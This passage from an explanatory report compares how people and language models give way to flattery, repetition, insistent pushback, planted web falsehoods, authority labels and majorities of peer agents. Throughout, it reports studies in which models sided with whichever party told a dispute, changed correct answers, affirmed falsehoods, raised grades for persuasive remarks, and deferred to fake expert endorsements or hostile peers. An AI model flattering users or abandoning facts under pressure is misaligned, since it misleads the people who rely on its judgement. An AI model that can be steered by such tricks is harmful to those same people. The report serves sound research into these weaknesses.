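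The study also tested how this agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either justified or wrong. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than the others did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from the critical one persuading people they were wrong.

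### Both sides of the same dispute

Endorsing a user who was in the right is not sycophantic, so a better test for an arbiter is to describe the same conflict in two separate conversations, once from each party's point of view. A model that takes the speaker's side will tell both parties that they were not at fault. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, includes this test and found that 11 models cleared both parties in 48% of cases.

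Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test with newer models in May 2026. They used 1,000 disputes based on r/AmITheAsshole posts, each described once by each party. In one, a 15-year-old is angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. They gave each description to the models through the programming interface that developers use and the apps that the public uses. The table gives the share of disputes in which the model told both parties that they were not at fault.

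| Model | Programming interface | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models did much better than the earlier average when tested through the programming interface, but all three did worse in their apps. The forum had sided with the original poster in every pair, so the ChatGPT app cleared the party at fault in at least 45% of disputes when that party told the story. If two neighbours each consult the app about their quarrel, both may well hear that they did nothing wrong, and the *Science* experiments suggest this could make each less willing to apologise.

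Companies add their own instructions to their apps, and these may include using a warm and supportive tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also increases sycophancy. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps caused the difference, and warmth would not explain why DeepSeek's model did better in its app. A court or council planning to use a model can't rely on results obtained by accessing it another way, even if the model has the same name.

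Reasoning settings may also matter. Klem and Peters kept extended reasoning off or low in the models that let them control it. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang (2026), found that DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, sided with both narrators less often. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model a better arbiter, since it comes from only one model.

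A high score on the two-sides test doesn't always mean a model is flattering the speaker. Klem and Peters allowed only two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, and in some quarrels nobody is to blame. The two accounts also present different evidence. In the mother's version, the evening out is "much-needed", a detail the teenager leaves out. A model that treats each account as accurate could clear both parties, whoever is speaking. People who heard only one account might do the same, but Klem and Peters did not give the pairs to people, so the test can't show whether models are worse than people at this task.

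*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the speaker from the story more carefully. The researchers wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans and child custody. For each dispute they fixed a set of facts and wrote a paragraph from each party's point of view. They compared how much the model supported a position (for example, that roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner) when the prompt called it "my" opinion and when it called it "their" opinion. The position was the same both times, so a consistent difference would show that the model favours the speaker.

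This design is closer to the work of an arbiter, who normally reads both parties' statements together. But in a court, the person talking to the model would probably be a clerk or a judge, so any sycophancy might favour the outcome that official seemed to expect. A clerk who writes "I think this appeal is hopeless, please assess it" could bias the result against a party who never spoke to the model.

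Yang and colleagues' results make this a reasonable worry. In one test, they gave the model a user's background and opinions and asked which of two positions it supported. The final versions of the three small models chose the user's position 92% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. Larger models may do better. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that models move towards a speaker's moral view only when it is close enough to their own, and that how close it must be varies between models. An official's mild leaning may therefore influence a model more easily than an extreme demand.

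### Praise for the evaluator

Sycophancy arises because training rewards a model for pleasing users. That doesn't imply that the model will give a user a better mark in return for a compliment. Testing whether it does requires an experiment in which the model evaluates something and only the compliment varies.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested language models as markers of mathematics solutions, adding persuasive remarks of seven kinds, including flattery, pleas for pity and appeals to authority. A fair marker should ignore such remarks, or perhaps penalise them. Overall, they influenced the marks substantially, and prompts meant to counter them were only partly successful. The paper singles out appeals to consistency, not flattery, as particularly influential. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's marks when the person being marked can add remarks, but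 weaker evidence that flattery in particular raises them.

The result also limits what can be concluded from Chun and Elkins's experiments, in which hardship stories had almost no effect. Mathematical solutions, like their loan applications, have a correct assessment, yet persuasive remarks changed the marks. This may be because checking a long solution leaves more room for doubt than comparing a credit score with a fixed minimum. If so, compliments might affect the mark for an essay even more, since an essay has no definite answer to check.

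Psychologists use the term "ingratiation" for attempts to win someone's favour through praise or agreement. In the *Science* experiments, participants evaluated the adviser after it had either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. They rated the quality of agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher, trusted the agreeable adviser more, and were more likely to say that they would use it again. The same preference could make a model sycophantic in training.

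In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although an AI system had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed AI adviser less and rated its reply lower, but its agreement made them just as sure that they were in the right as agreement from a supposed person did. This resembles the effect of flattery from someone whose motives are suspect. The experiment did not test flattery that people know to be insincere, because nobody told the participants that the adviser didn't mean what it said.

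These results can't show whether people or models are easier to flatter, because the people were judging an adviser that had approved of their conduct, while the models were marking someone else's mathematics. A matched comparison would give human markers and current models the same solutions, with and without a compliment, and compare how much the marks change. It could also test insincere praise by putting the same compliment at the top of every solution in a batch, so that any marker who reads several can see that it means nothing.

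## Repeated falsehoods and repeated objections

People can come to accept a false claim through repetition alone. Suppose a planning officer must decide whether to approve a phone mast. Forty letters contain the same false sentence about radiation, and by the fortieth it sounds familiar. One resident keeps telephoning and won't accept that the sentence is false. When the officer looks it up, dozens of websites repeat it. A language model doing the officer's job would face the same familiarity, insistence and volume, and it might resist one and give in to another.

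### Familiar statements

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. As Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák recount in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), students rated 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more valid than those that came up only once, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. Knowledge gives limited protection, since later experiments found the effect even for claims that contradicted what participants already knew.

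The closest comparison between people and a model is now several years old. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 British residents and another 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each participant rated 32 statements, for instance on how interesting they were, and then another 32, half of them repeated from the first batch. Many of the statements were obscure, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches".

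Truth ratings ran from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). For a statement in the middle of the scale, an earlier encounter raised the rating by 0.26 points among people and 0.54 in the model. The intervals are wide (0.12 to 0.39 for people, 0.22 to 0.95 for the model), so the model may not really have been twice as susceptible. Griffin and colleagues fitted a line to the ratings,

*r*′ = *r* + offset + tilt × (*r* − 3.5),

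where *r* is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, and *r*′ its rating from those who had. The offset is the rise for a middling statement, and the tilt shows how the rise depends on how plausible the statement seemed at the start. Among people the tilt was −0.15, so a statement with a rating of 2 rose by about 0.49 and one with a rating of 5 by only 0.04. The model's tilt was similar. Familiarity therefore did most for the statements that had seemed doubtful. It did nothing, in people or in the model, when the participant's first task had been to rate the statement's truth.

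People had to remember the statements, while the model kept no memory between prompts, so the researchers copied its earlier ratings into the second prompt. Fluency is an unlikely explanation for a model, which does as much computation on a familiar sentence as on a new one. But the earlier copy is still part of the text the model is processing, so it can change the probabilities.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer models in 2026, using the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user who read five short news feeds. One statement appeared in all five, among others that appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, for truth in some runs and for importance, interest or cheerfulness in others. The researchers included the other ratings because familiarity can raise ratings of every kind, which psychologists call the mere exposure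 effect. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model (year of release) | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

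Bouleimen and colleagues count Gemma as showing the illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. A planning officer would have reason to worry about either model, since both rated repeated claims a full point higher for truth. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change detectably, and it rated repeated statements slightly less interesting.

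The study included no people, and its figures can't be compared with the 0.26 points in the earlier experiment. The models saw each repeated statement five times, and in people more repetitions produce a stronger effect. All four models are small. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did (25% versus 24%), so the same claim may gain more in one case file than in another.

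A model unaffected by a claim's familiarity may still change its answers in a conversation. Bouleimen and colleagues contrast GPT-5-nano's result with that of Geng and colleagues, who earlier reported a 54.7% shift in the larger GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion.

### Insistence in a conversation

Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested what happens when a user refuses to drop a false claim, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026. They used 100 false statements. According to Inc. Russia, these ranged from obvious errors, such as that cheese is green, to more plausible ones, such as that coffee stunts growth. In one experiment the researchers repeated a statement up to 50 times in the same conversation. In another they worked through 33 prompts that began with calm disagreement and ended with insults. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT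 a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu*, a Czech report on the study, adds that the arguments included false citations. These are the shares of responses in which five of the seven models affirmed the falsehood:

| Model (year of release) | Under repetition | Under argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 1.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.9% | 0.1% |
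| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.08% | 3.5% |

The other two models, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024), affirmed the repeated falsehood in 1.4% and 3.1% of responses. Most of these rates are low. With 100 statements and 50 repetitions, a model gave up to 5,000 responses, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.08% is at most four responses. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that GPT-3.5, the clear exception, rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first and agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions.

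Argument reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 and both GPT-4o models but raised it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, most of all, DeepSeek-R1. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful because the model often replied with sarcasm, and the researchers could not always tell whether it agreed. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) also describes "reverberation", in which some models accepted a statement, rejected it a few messages later and then accepted it again, so a user's result depended on when the conversation stopped.

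Resisting a falsehood and recovering from it seem to be different abilities. When the researchers showed the models their own errors and asked them to reconsider, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors, and GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors, too few to conclude much.

Six of the seven models date from before 2025, and newer results look worse. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at COP31 in November 2026. For part of it, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, which *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes only as leading models. The researchers began by simply disagreeing, then claimed expertise and cited invented evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some went as far as agreeing with a falsehood,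 for example by denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

News outlets disagree about what the report's most quoted figure, eight in ten, measures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models abandoned correct answers eight times out of ten when a user mildly disagreed. Global Issues and IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* report that, of the answers that changed, eight in ten did so at the first mild objection. The second reading must be right. The models started at around 90% accuracy, so losing eight in ten correct answers would have lowered accuracy by about 70 points, twice the 31 to 35 points that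 the report gives. If eight tenths of that smaller fall came at the first objection, mild disagreement alone overturned roughly three in ten correct answers.

This is still a lot. Most of the answers that changed did so before the user had offered any evidence, so the models seem to have been responding to the disagreement itself. That fits the habit of agreeing with the user that training can produce. The same report found that even the best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time about whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A model with this weakness might well accept invented evidence, but that wouldn't explain the answers that changed before any was offered.

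### Why the rates differ

In Sinha's multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini gave up most of its correct answers under one kind of pushback or another, but in the Arizona study it affirmed falsehoods in fewer than 1% of its responses. The difference must come from what the experimenters asked the model to do and how they scored its responses.

It is easier for a model to drop a right answer than to affirm a particular wrong one. When a user only doubts the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, switching to any other option counts as a failure, whereas a model told that cheese is green fails only if it agrees. GPT-4o-mini rarely gave in when Sinha's users proposed a particular wrong option, which is much closer to the Arizona result.

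Other models may respond differently to a named answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that, for short factual questions, the answer the user names accounts for almost all of the persuasive effect on the model. Models could therefore rank quite differently on withstanding doubt than on withstanding a specific false claim.

The rates also depend on whether responses or conversations are counted. A model that affirmed a falsehood exactly once in every 50-message conversation would do so in 2% of its responses but in 100% of its conversations. The Arizona percentages are shares of responses, while the UNESCO figure is a fall in accuracy. GPT-3.5 affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its responses, which corresponded to 18% of statements by the end. However, the choice of unit alone can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate, because the four responses in which it affirmed a falsehood can involve at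 most four of the 100 statements.

An answer can also become vague instead of wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) distinguishes the two outcomes. When models could reason before answering, a user's false belief less often turned a correct answer into an uncertain one, but more often turned an uncertain answer into a wrong one. A test that scores answers only as right or wrong would miss some of these changes. Uncertainty matters in a planning decision because an officer who starts to treat a settled fact as debatable has already conceded a good deal.

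Some tests don't measure how often models change their answers without pressure. In its review of earlier methods, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes one that challenged ten models in several wordings but never repeated a question without a challenge. Models generate text partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway, but in such a test every change looks like giving in to the challenge.

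Two other projects from 2026 check the model's initial position more carefully. *SPINE* (2026) counts a collapse only if the model first stated the correct position, which excludes cases where it never knew the answer. In every model tested, collapses became more common as the number of turns increased. This is compatible with the UNESCO report, since a first objection can cause most of the collapses and later ones can still add to them. The models held out better against stereotypes than against factual errors. *SPINE* suggests that developers train models to refuse stereotypes but don't give them comparable training in holding on to a fact. If that is right, a court or council can infer little about a model's firmness on a disputed measurement from its firmness about offensive claims.

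Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) used a different method to check what each model knew. As one of them explains in Stuff (2026), they had a model write true and false statements about a film or book, then asked it in a separate conversation which ones were true. They then repeated its own false statements to it, in phrases such as "I really love the scene where…". Models sometimes accepted a scene that they had just identified as invented. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that a follow-up nudge increased agreement with the false claim by 28 percent. Of the five systems, Claude resisted best, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close and Gemini and DeepSeek further behind, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. Accepting an invented film scene is a less serious error than misreporting climate science, and the researchers warn that films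 and novels may be a poor guide to other subjects.

### When an objection should change an answer

Giving way to an objection isn't always a mistake, because people often object for good reason. How much an objection should count depends on how sure the model was and on how well the user distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In odds,

odds that the answer is wrong, after the objection = odds before × P(objection if wrong) / P(objection if right).

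If a model is right 90% of the time, the odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 9. An objection makes an answer more likely wrong than right only if users are more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. A user who objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones is quite discerning, but their objection raises the odds only to 6 to 9, so the answer still has a 60% chance of being right. An objection from a user who disputes every mainstream statement about the climate is no evidence that a particular statement is wrong, because that user would have objected either way.

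Fifty messages from one person contain little more information than the first, whereas objections from fifty people who had each checked the answer independently would add up. An ideal listener would therefore adjust its view mostly after one person's first objection and hardly at all after the repeats. The UNESCO models showed roughly this timing, but they gave way too often to an objection that deserved little weight.

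The same calculation makes one of the Arizona results look more reasonable. The less familiar statements made up 18% of the total but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as the rest. A model with less information about a subject should be less sure of its answer and easier to persuade. That is sensible if the user knows more than the model, but a lying user can exploit it.

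*Not One Belief* gives stronger evidence that models weigh objections badly. An empty challenge, which disputes an answer without offering another, led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. They may have failed to fix wrong answers partly because a model that gets a question wrong often doesn't know the right answer, and the challenge doesn't supply it. These models would have been more selective if they had ignored empty challenges altogether.

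People might do no better. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the persistent speaker was an AI system. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and in the main experiments they allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth in the average change. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

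However, arguments against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for it did, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. False arguments also had little influence on what participants wrote in mock social media posts. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

These experiments show that a persistent speaker can lead people away from the truth, but they don't show whether people give in more or less easily than models. The participants started out unsure, while the UNESCO models had already given the right answer. The participants also heard detailed arguments, whereas most of the UNESCO answers that changed did so after mild disagreement. Someone who is sure that carbon dioxide drives climate change probably wouldn't drop the idea because a stranger said "I don't think that is right", but none of this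 work tested that.

### False claims in bulk

Someone may be able to mislead a model without talking to it, by publishing a false claim on many websites, because developers train models on text from the web and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The search system finds pages that match the question and adds them to the text the model is processing. A claim that fills the search results has an advantage because it appears several times in that text and the model has little other information to use.

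How well planted falsehoods work depends on how much reliable material exists. Suppose a search picks five pages at random from those matching a question, and 30 of the matching pages are false ones that someone has planted. If only three reliable pages exist, all five results will be false about 60% of the time. If 300 exist, the chance is less than one in 200,000, though at least one false page will turn up in about 38% of searches. Real search engines rank reputable sites higher, so the true figures would differ, but planted claims should still succeed most often on subjects that few others have written about, which probably include disputes over local phone masts.

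Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a warning from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, that web search had made chatbots more prone to spread falsehoods during breaking news. The chatbots drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims. TechBriefly (2025) explains that the audit used three kinds of prompt, including neutral questions and leading questions that treated the claim as true. On average, the chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Mezha, a Ukrainian outlet, gives rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40%. It also reports an earlier NewsGuard finding that leading chatbots reproduced false content from the pro-Kremlin Pravda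 network of websites 33% of the time.

The rates for single chatbots are rough. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, three for each of ten claims, so Claude's 10% is three answers and ChatGPT's 40% is twelve. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error on ChatGPT's rate would be about plus or minus 18 points. Part of the rise from 18% to 35% also comes from chatbots no longer refusing questions. They had refused some of the earlier ones, which kept them from repeating falsehoods but also from correcting them. By 2025 they answered every question.

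The newest audit, reported in August 2026, found much better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chatbots may have improved, but the two audits used different claims and questions, so comparing them can't establish by how much. The summaries' weaker results are consistent with Klem and Peters's tests of sycophancy, in which results also depended on how the public reached the model.

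Search engines are the closest thing to a human baseline in any of these audits, because they show what a person looking up the same story would have found, though not what that person would have believed. Someone who sees ten links may notice that nine come from unfamiliar sites, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer depends on the chatbot to detect this.

None of these audits isolates the effect of volume. When a chatbot answers a leading question with a falsehood, it may have found the falsehood online or may have gone along with the user. In NewsGuard's audit of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, the error rate was 50% in English and 56.6% in French, and Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* stresses that the rate depended strongly on how the question was worded. Chatbots also make mistakes that nobody planted. The British fact-checking charity Full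 Fact found that ChatGPT had said a video from Glasgow showed a fire in Tel Aviv. To measure the effect of volume, an experimenter would have to keep the question fixed and vary only how many of the retrieved pages contain the false claim.

### A matched test of insistence

A fair test of insistence would give people and current models the same questions in the same text chat, with people earning money for correct answers. Both would first answer and rate their confidence. The experimenter would then compare people and models whose first answers were correct and equally confident, since a person who was guessing will change answers more readily than a model that was certain.

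The experimenter should randomly vary what follows the first answer. Some participants would see the question again, which shows how often answers change without pressure. Others would get one plain objection, the same objection several times, or an objection from someone claiming expertise. The experimenter should also object to wrong answers and sometimes offer the right one, so that the test measures whether participants accept valid corrections as well as whether they resist false ones. The experimenter should separately count how often participants adopt the false claim, become unsure, or return to the right answer.

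If plain disagreement overturned 30% of the models' correct answers and 20% of people's, the effect size *h* would be about 0.23. The experiment would need about 290 independent decisions each from people and models, spread over many questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Faced with fifty repetitions, most people would leave, or would agree just to end the conversation. The test should let them leave and count how many do, because leaving is a form of resistance that a model in a chat usually lacks. It should also ask for a final answer in private, after the other speaker has gone. A person who says "fine, you're right" and then writes down the original answer has kept their judgement. For a model, the equivalent is a new conversation without the objections. The model may well return to its first answer there, but if it has to rule on the phone mast at the end of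 the argument, every objection will still be in its context.

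## Arguments, experts and majorities

Besides repeated claims and objections, a planning officer hears things that may justify changing a decision, such as a better argument, an engineer's opinion, or the same conclusion from many people who have each looked at the evidence. All of these can be faked, so the officer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### The same arguments put to people and to models

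The closest general comparison is the study of ChangeMyView, in which Chen and colleagues had eight models judge replies that real posters had or had not marked as changing their minds. Agreement between the models and the posters was poor. The study measures it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, κ here equals a simple difference:

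κ = (share of successful replies the model accepted) − (share of unsuccessful replies it accepted).

It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini (2024) to 0.178 for GPT-5.5 (2026). The error rates imply that GLM-4.7 (2025), playing the poster, accepted about 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) accepted 84% and 75%. GLM-4.7 was much harder to persuade, but the two models were almost equally bad at picking out the replies that had changed a person's mind.

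This doesn't show that the models judge arguments badly. A reply can persuade someone without being sound, and another person reading the same thread might also struggle to tell which reply had worked, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. But the models mostly agreed with each other much more than with the posters (κ of 0.19 to 0.55), which suggests that the models share standards that the posters don't.

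To find out what those standards are, the researchers examined how features of the replies were related to success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
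| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists and bullet points | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to novelty. Replies that moved away from the post's vocabulary did better with people and worse with models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the topic. This measure of novelty is crude because a reply that makes an old point in new words counts as novel. Assertive language helped a little with people and had no detectable effect on models.

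Chen and colleagues also describe the models as more responsive to formatting than people, but the odds ratios for the two groups are almost the same. The models' result was statistically significant and the human result fell just short of significance, probably because the eight models made eight times as many judgements.

Signs of credibility, such as personal experience or professional expertise, seem to have influenced the models more than the posters. Replies that combined credibility, emotion and reasoning persuaded 57% of the posters and, on average, 66% of the models. Purely emotional replies succeeded 42% of the time with posters and 24% of the time with models. For replies that combined emotion with credibility, the rates were 43% and 49%. There were fewer than a hundred replies of either kind, so the size of this contrast is very uncertain.

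The human data have limits too. The posters had invited strangers to change their minds, and the forum's users are probably younger and more politically engaged than the public. Some replies counted as failures may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post.

The models' extra resistance as observers was greatest for replies that used reasoning, which lost about 24 to 26 points, compared with 14 to 20 for other replies. People usually expect a message to influence others more than themselves, the opposite of what the models did. An official who asks a model whether an argument would convince a committee may therefore get a much more sceptical answer than one who asks the model to act as a committee member.

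### Who is said to be speaking

In the forum replies, an expert's claim to expertise came with the expert's arguments. To separate the two, an experimenter can keep the text fixed and change only its label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with people and models on the same task. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Participants chose which of two passages better matched a named style, such as a sonnet. Some saw no labels, some saw the true authors, and some saw the labels reversed. These are the shares who chose GPT-4's passage:

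| | No labels | True labels | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people 13.7 points (*h* = 0.28) and models 34.3 points (*h* = 0.70) towards the passage with the human label. The researchers tested models from the major commercial providers between April and June 2025.

This is one of the best comparisons in the field because people and models had the same passages, question and random assignment. The models were clearly more susceptible. Queneau's fame doesn't explain their result, since the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on them. However, judgments of literary style have no correct answer, and a label may matter less when a reader can check the claim.

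In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions with known correct answers in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line saying, without reasons, that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. The higher the rank, the more the models generally moved towards the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong.

On one set of medical questions, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, scored 54.3% when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and did not rise when the student endorsed the right one. When a board-certified physician gave the endorsement, accuracy rose by 38.1 points if the answer was right and fell by 35.6 if it was wrong. The model was also more confident in its errors when a physician had endorsed them.

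It isn't obvious that this is a weakness, since a doctor's opinion on a medical question is evidence. If the physician is right with probability *p*, the model's accuracy in percent is

92.4*p* + 18.7(1 − *p*),

which is better than its unaided 54.3% whenever *p* is above about 48%. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would reach 85%. The danger is that the model can't check the label. Anyone who can type "a board-certified physician thinks" can push its accuracy down to 19%.

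Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. That is doubtful, because they read each answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters without letting it write out any reasoning first. They also had no human comparison, so it is unknown whether medical students would defer to a physician more or less than the models did.

A label can also change how a model interprets the question. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. It may have been judging whether such a person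 would say this rather than whether the statement was right.

People respond to labels too. The same paper cites a 2018 study in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when these supposedly came from their own party's politicians. The two experiments used different statements and labels, so they can't show whose bias is larger.

Two other studies concern labels inside groups of models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) concludes that human experts influence models more than other models do, which fits the preference for human authors that Haverals and Martin found. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) warns that even an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour of a speaker's shirt, could come to signal influence in a group of models. Unlike a real qualification, which is at least some evidence that a speaker is right, such an attribute is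 no evidence at all.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch ran the standard experiment on how majorities influence people. A participant sat in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. Each person said which of three lines matched a reference line, and on most trials the others all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn.

Asch's line-matching task was so easy that people judging alone made errors less than 1% of the time. In his 1955 account in *Scientific American*, he reported that participants facing a unanimous group gave its wrong answer about 37% of the time, although roughly a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had almost no effect, but the error rate rose to about 14% with two opponents and about 32% with three. Larger groups added little. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter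 of their usual level.

Psychologists distinguish between informational influence, where people go along with a group because the others may know better, and normative influence, where they do so because standing out may be unpleasant. Asch designed his line-judgment task to minimize informational influence. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* points out that models feel no embarrassment, so their conformity must come from habits learned in training, from their instructions, or from an estimate of how reliable the others are.

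### A deciding model among five peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) adapted Asch's design to a model that consults others before it decides. Five peer models each gave the deciding model an answer and a reason. The researchers had secretly told some of these peers, the hostile ones, to argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the deciding model correctly answered questions about people of different races, each asked after a short passage that contained the answer. The peers were copies of the deciding model, except that o4-mini's hostile peers were GPT-4o.

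| Deciding model (year) | No wrong peers | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 90.7% | 83.3% | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | 94.2% | 73.4% | 48.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 99.2% | 95.8% | 76.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 92.2% | 89.0% | 78.1% | 51.8% |
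| o4-mini (2025) | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 71.7% |

Most of the models lost little accuracy when two of their five peers were wrong, but much more when three were. When all five were wrong, the losses ranged from 28 points for o4-mini to 91 for Gemma 3 12B. In one example from a similar set of questions, a passage described a man throwing a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him. When asked who had started the fight, Qwen2.5 14B answered that nobody could tell, and gave as a reason that most of the responses supported this answer.

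Comparing these losses with Asch's 37% does not show that models conform more than people. Ko and colleagues told the deciding model to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and its general instructions were to combine the agents' views into one conclusion. Asch's participants had no such instruction. A model that followed its peers may have been doing as it was told, and the study did not test people with the same request.

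Giving way to a majority can also be sensible. Suppose a judge is right with probability *p*, and each peer independently chooses the right one of two answers with probability *q*. If *a* peers agree with the judge and *d* disagree, then

odds that the judge is right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^(*a* − *d*).

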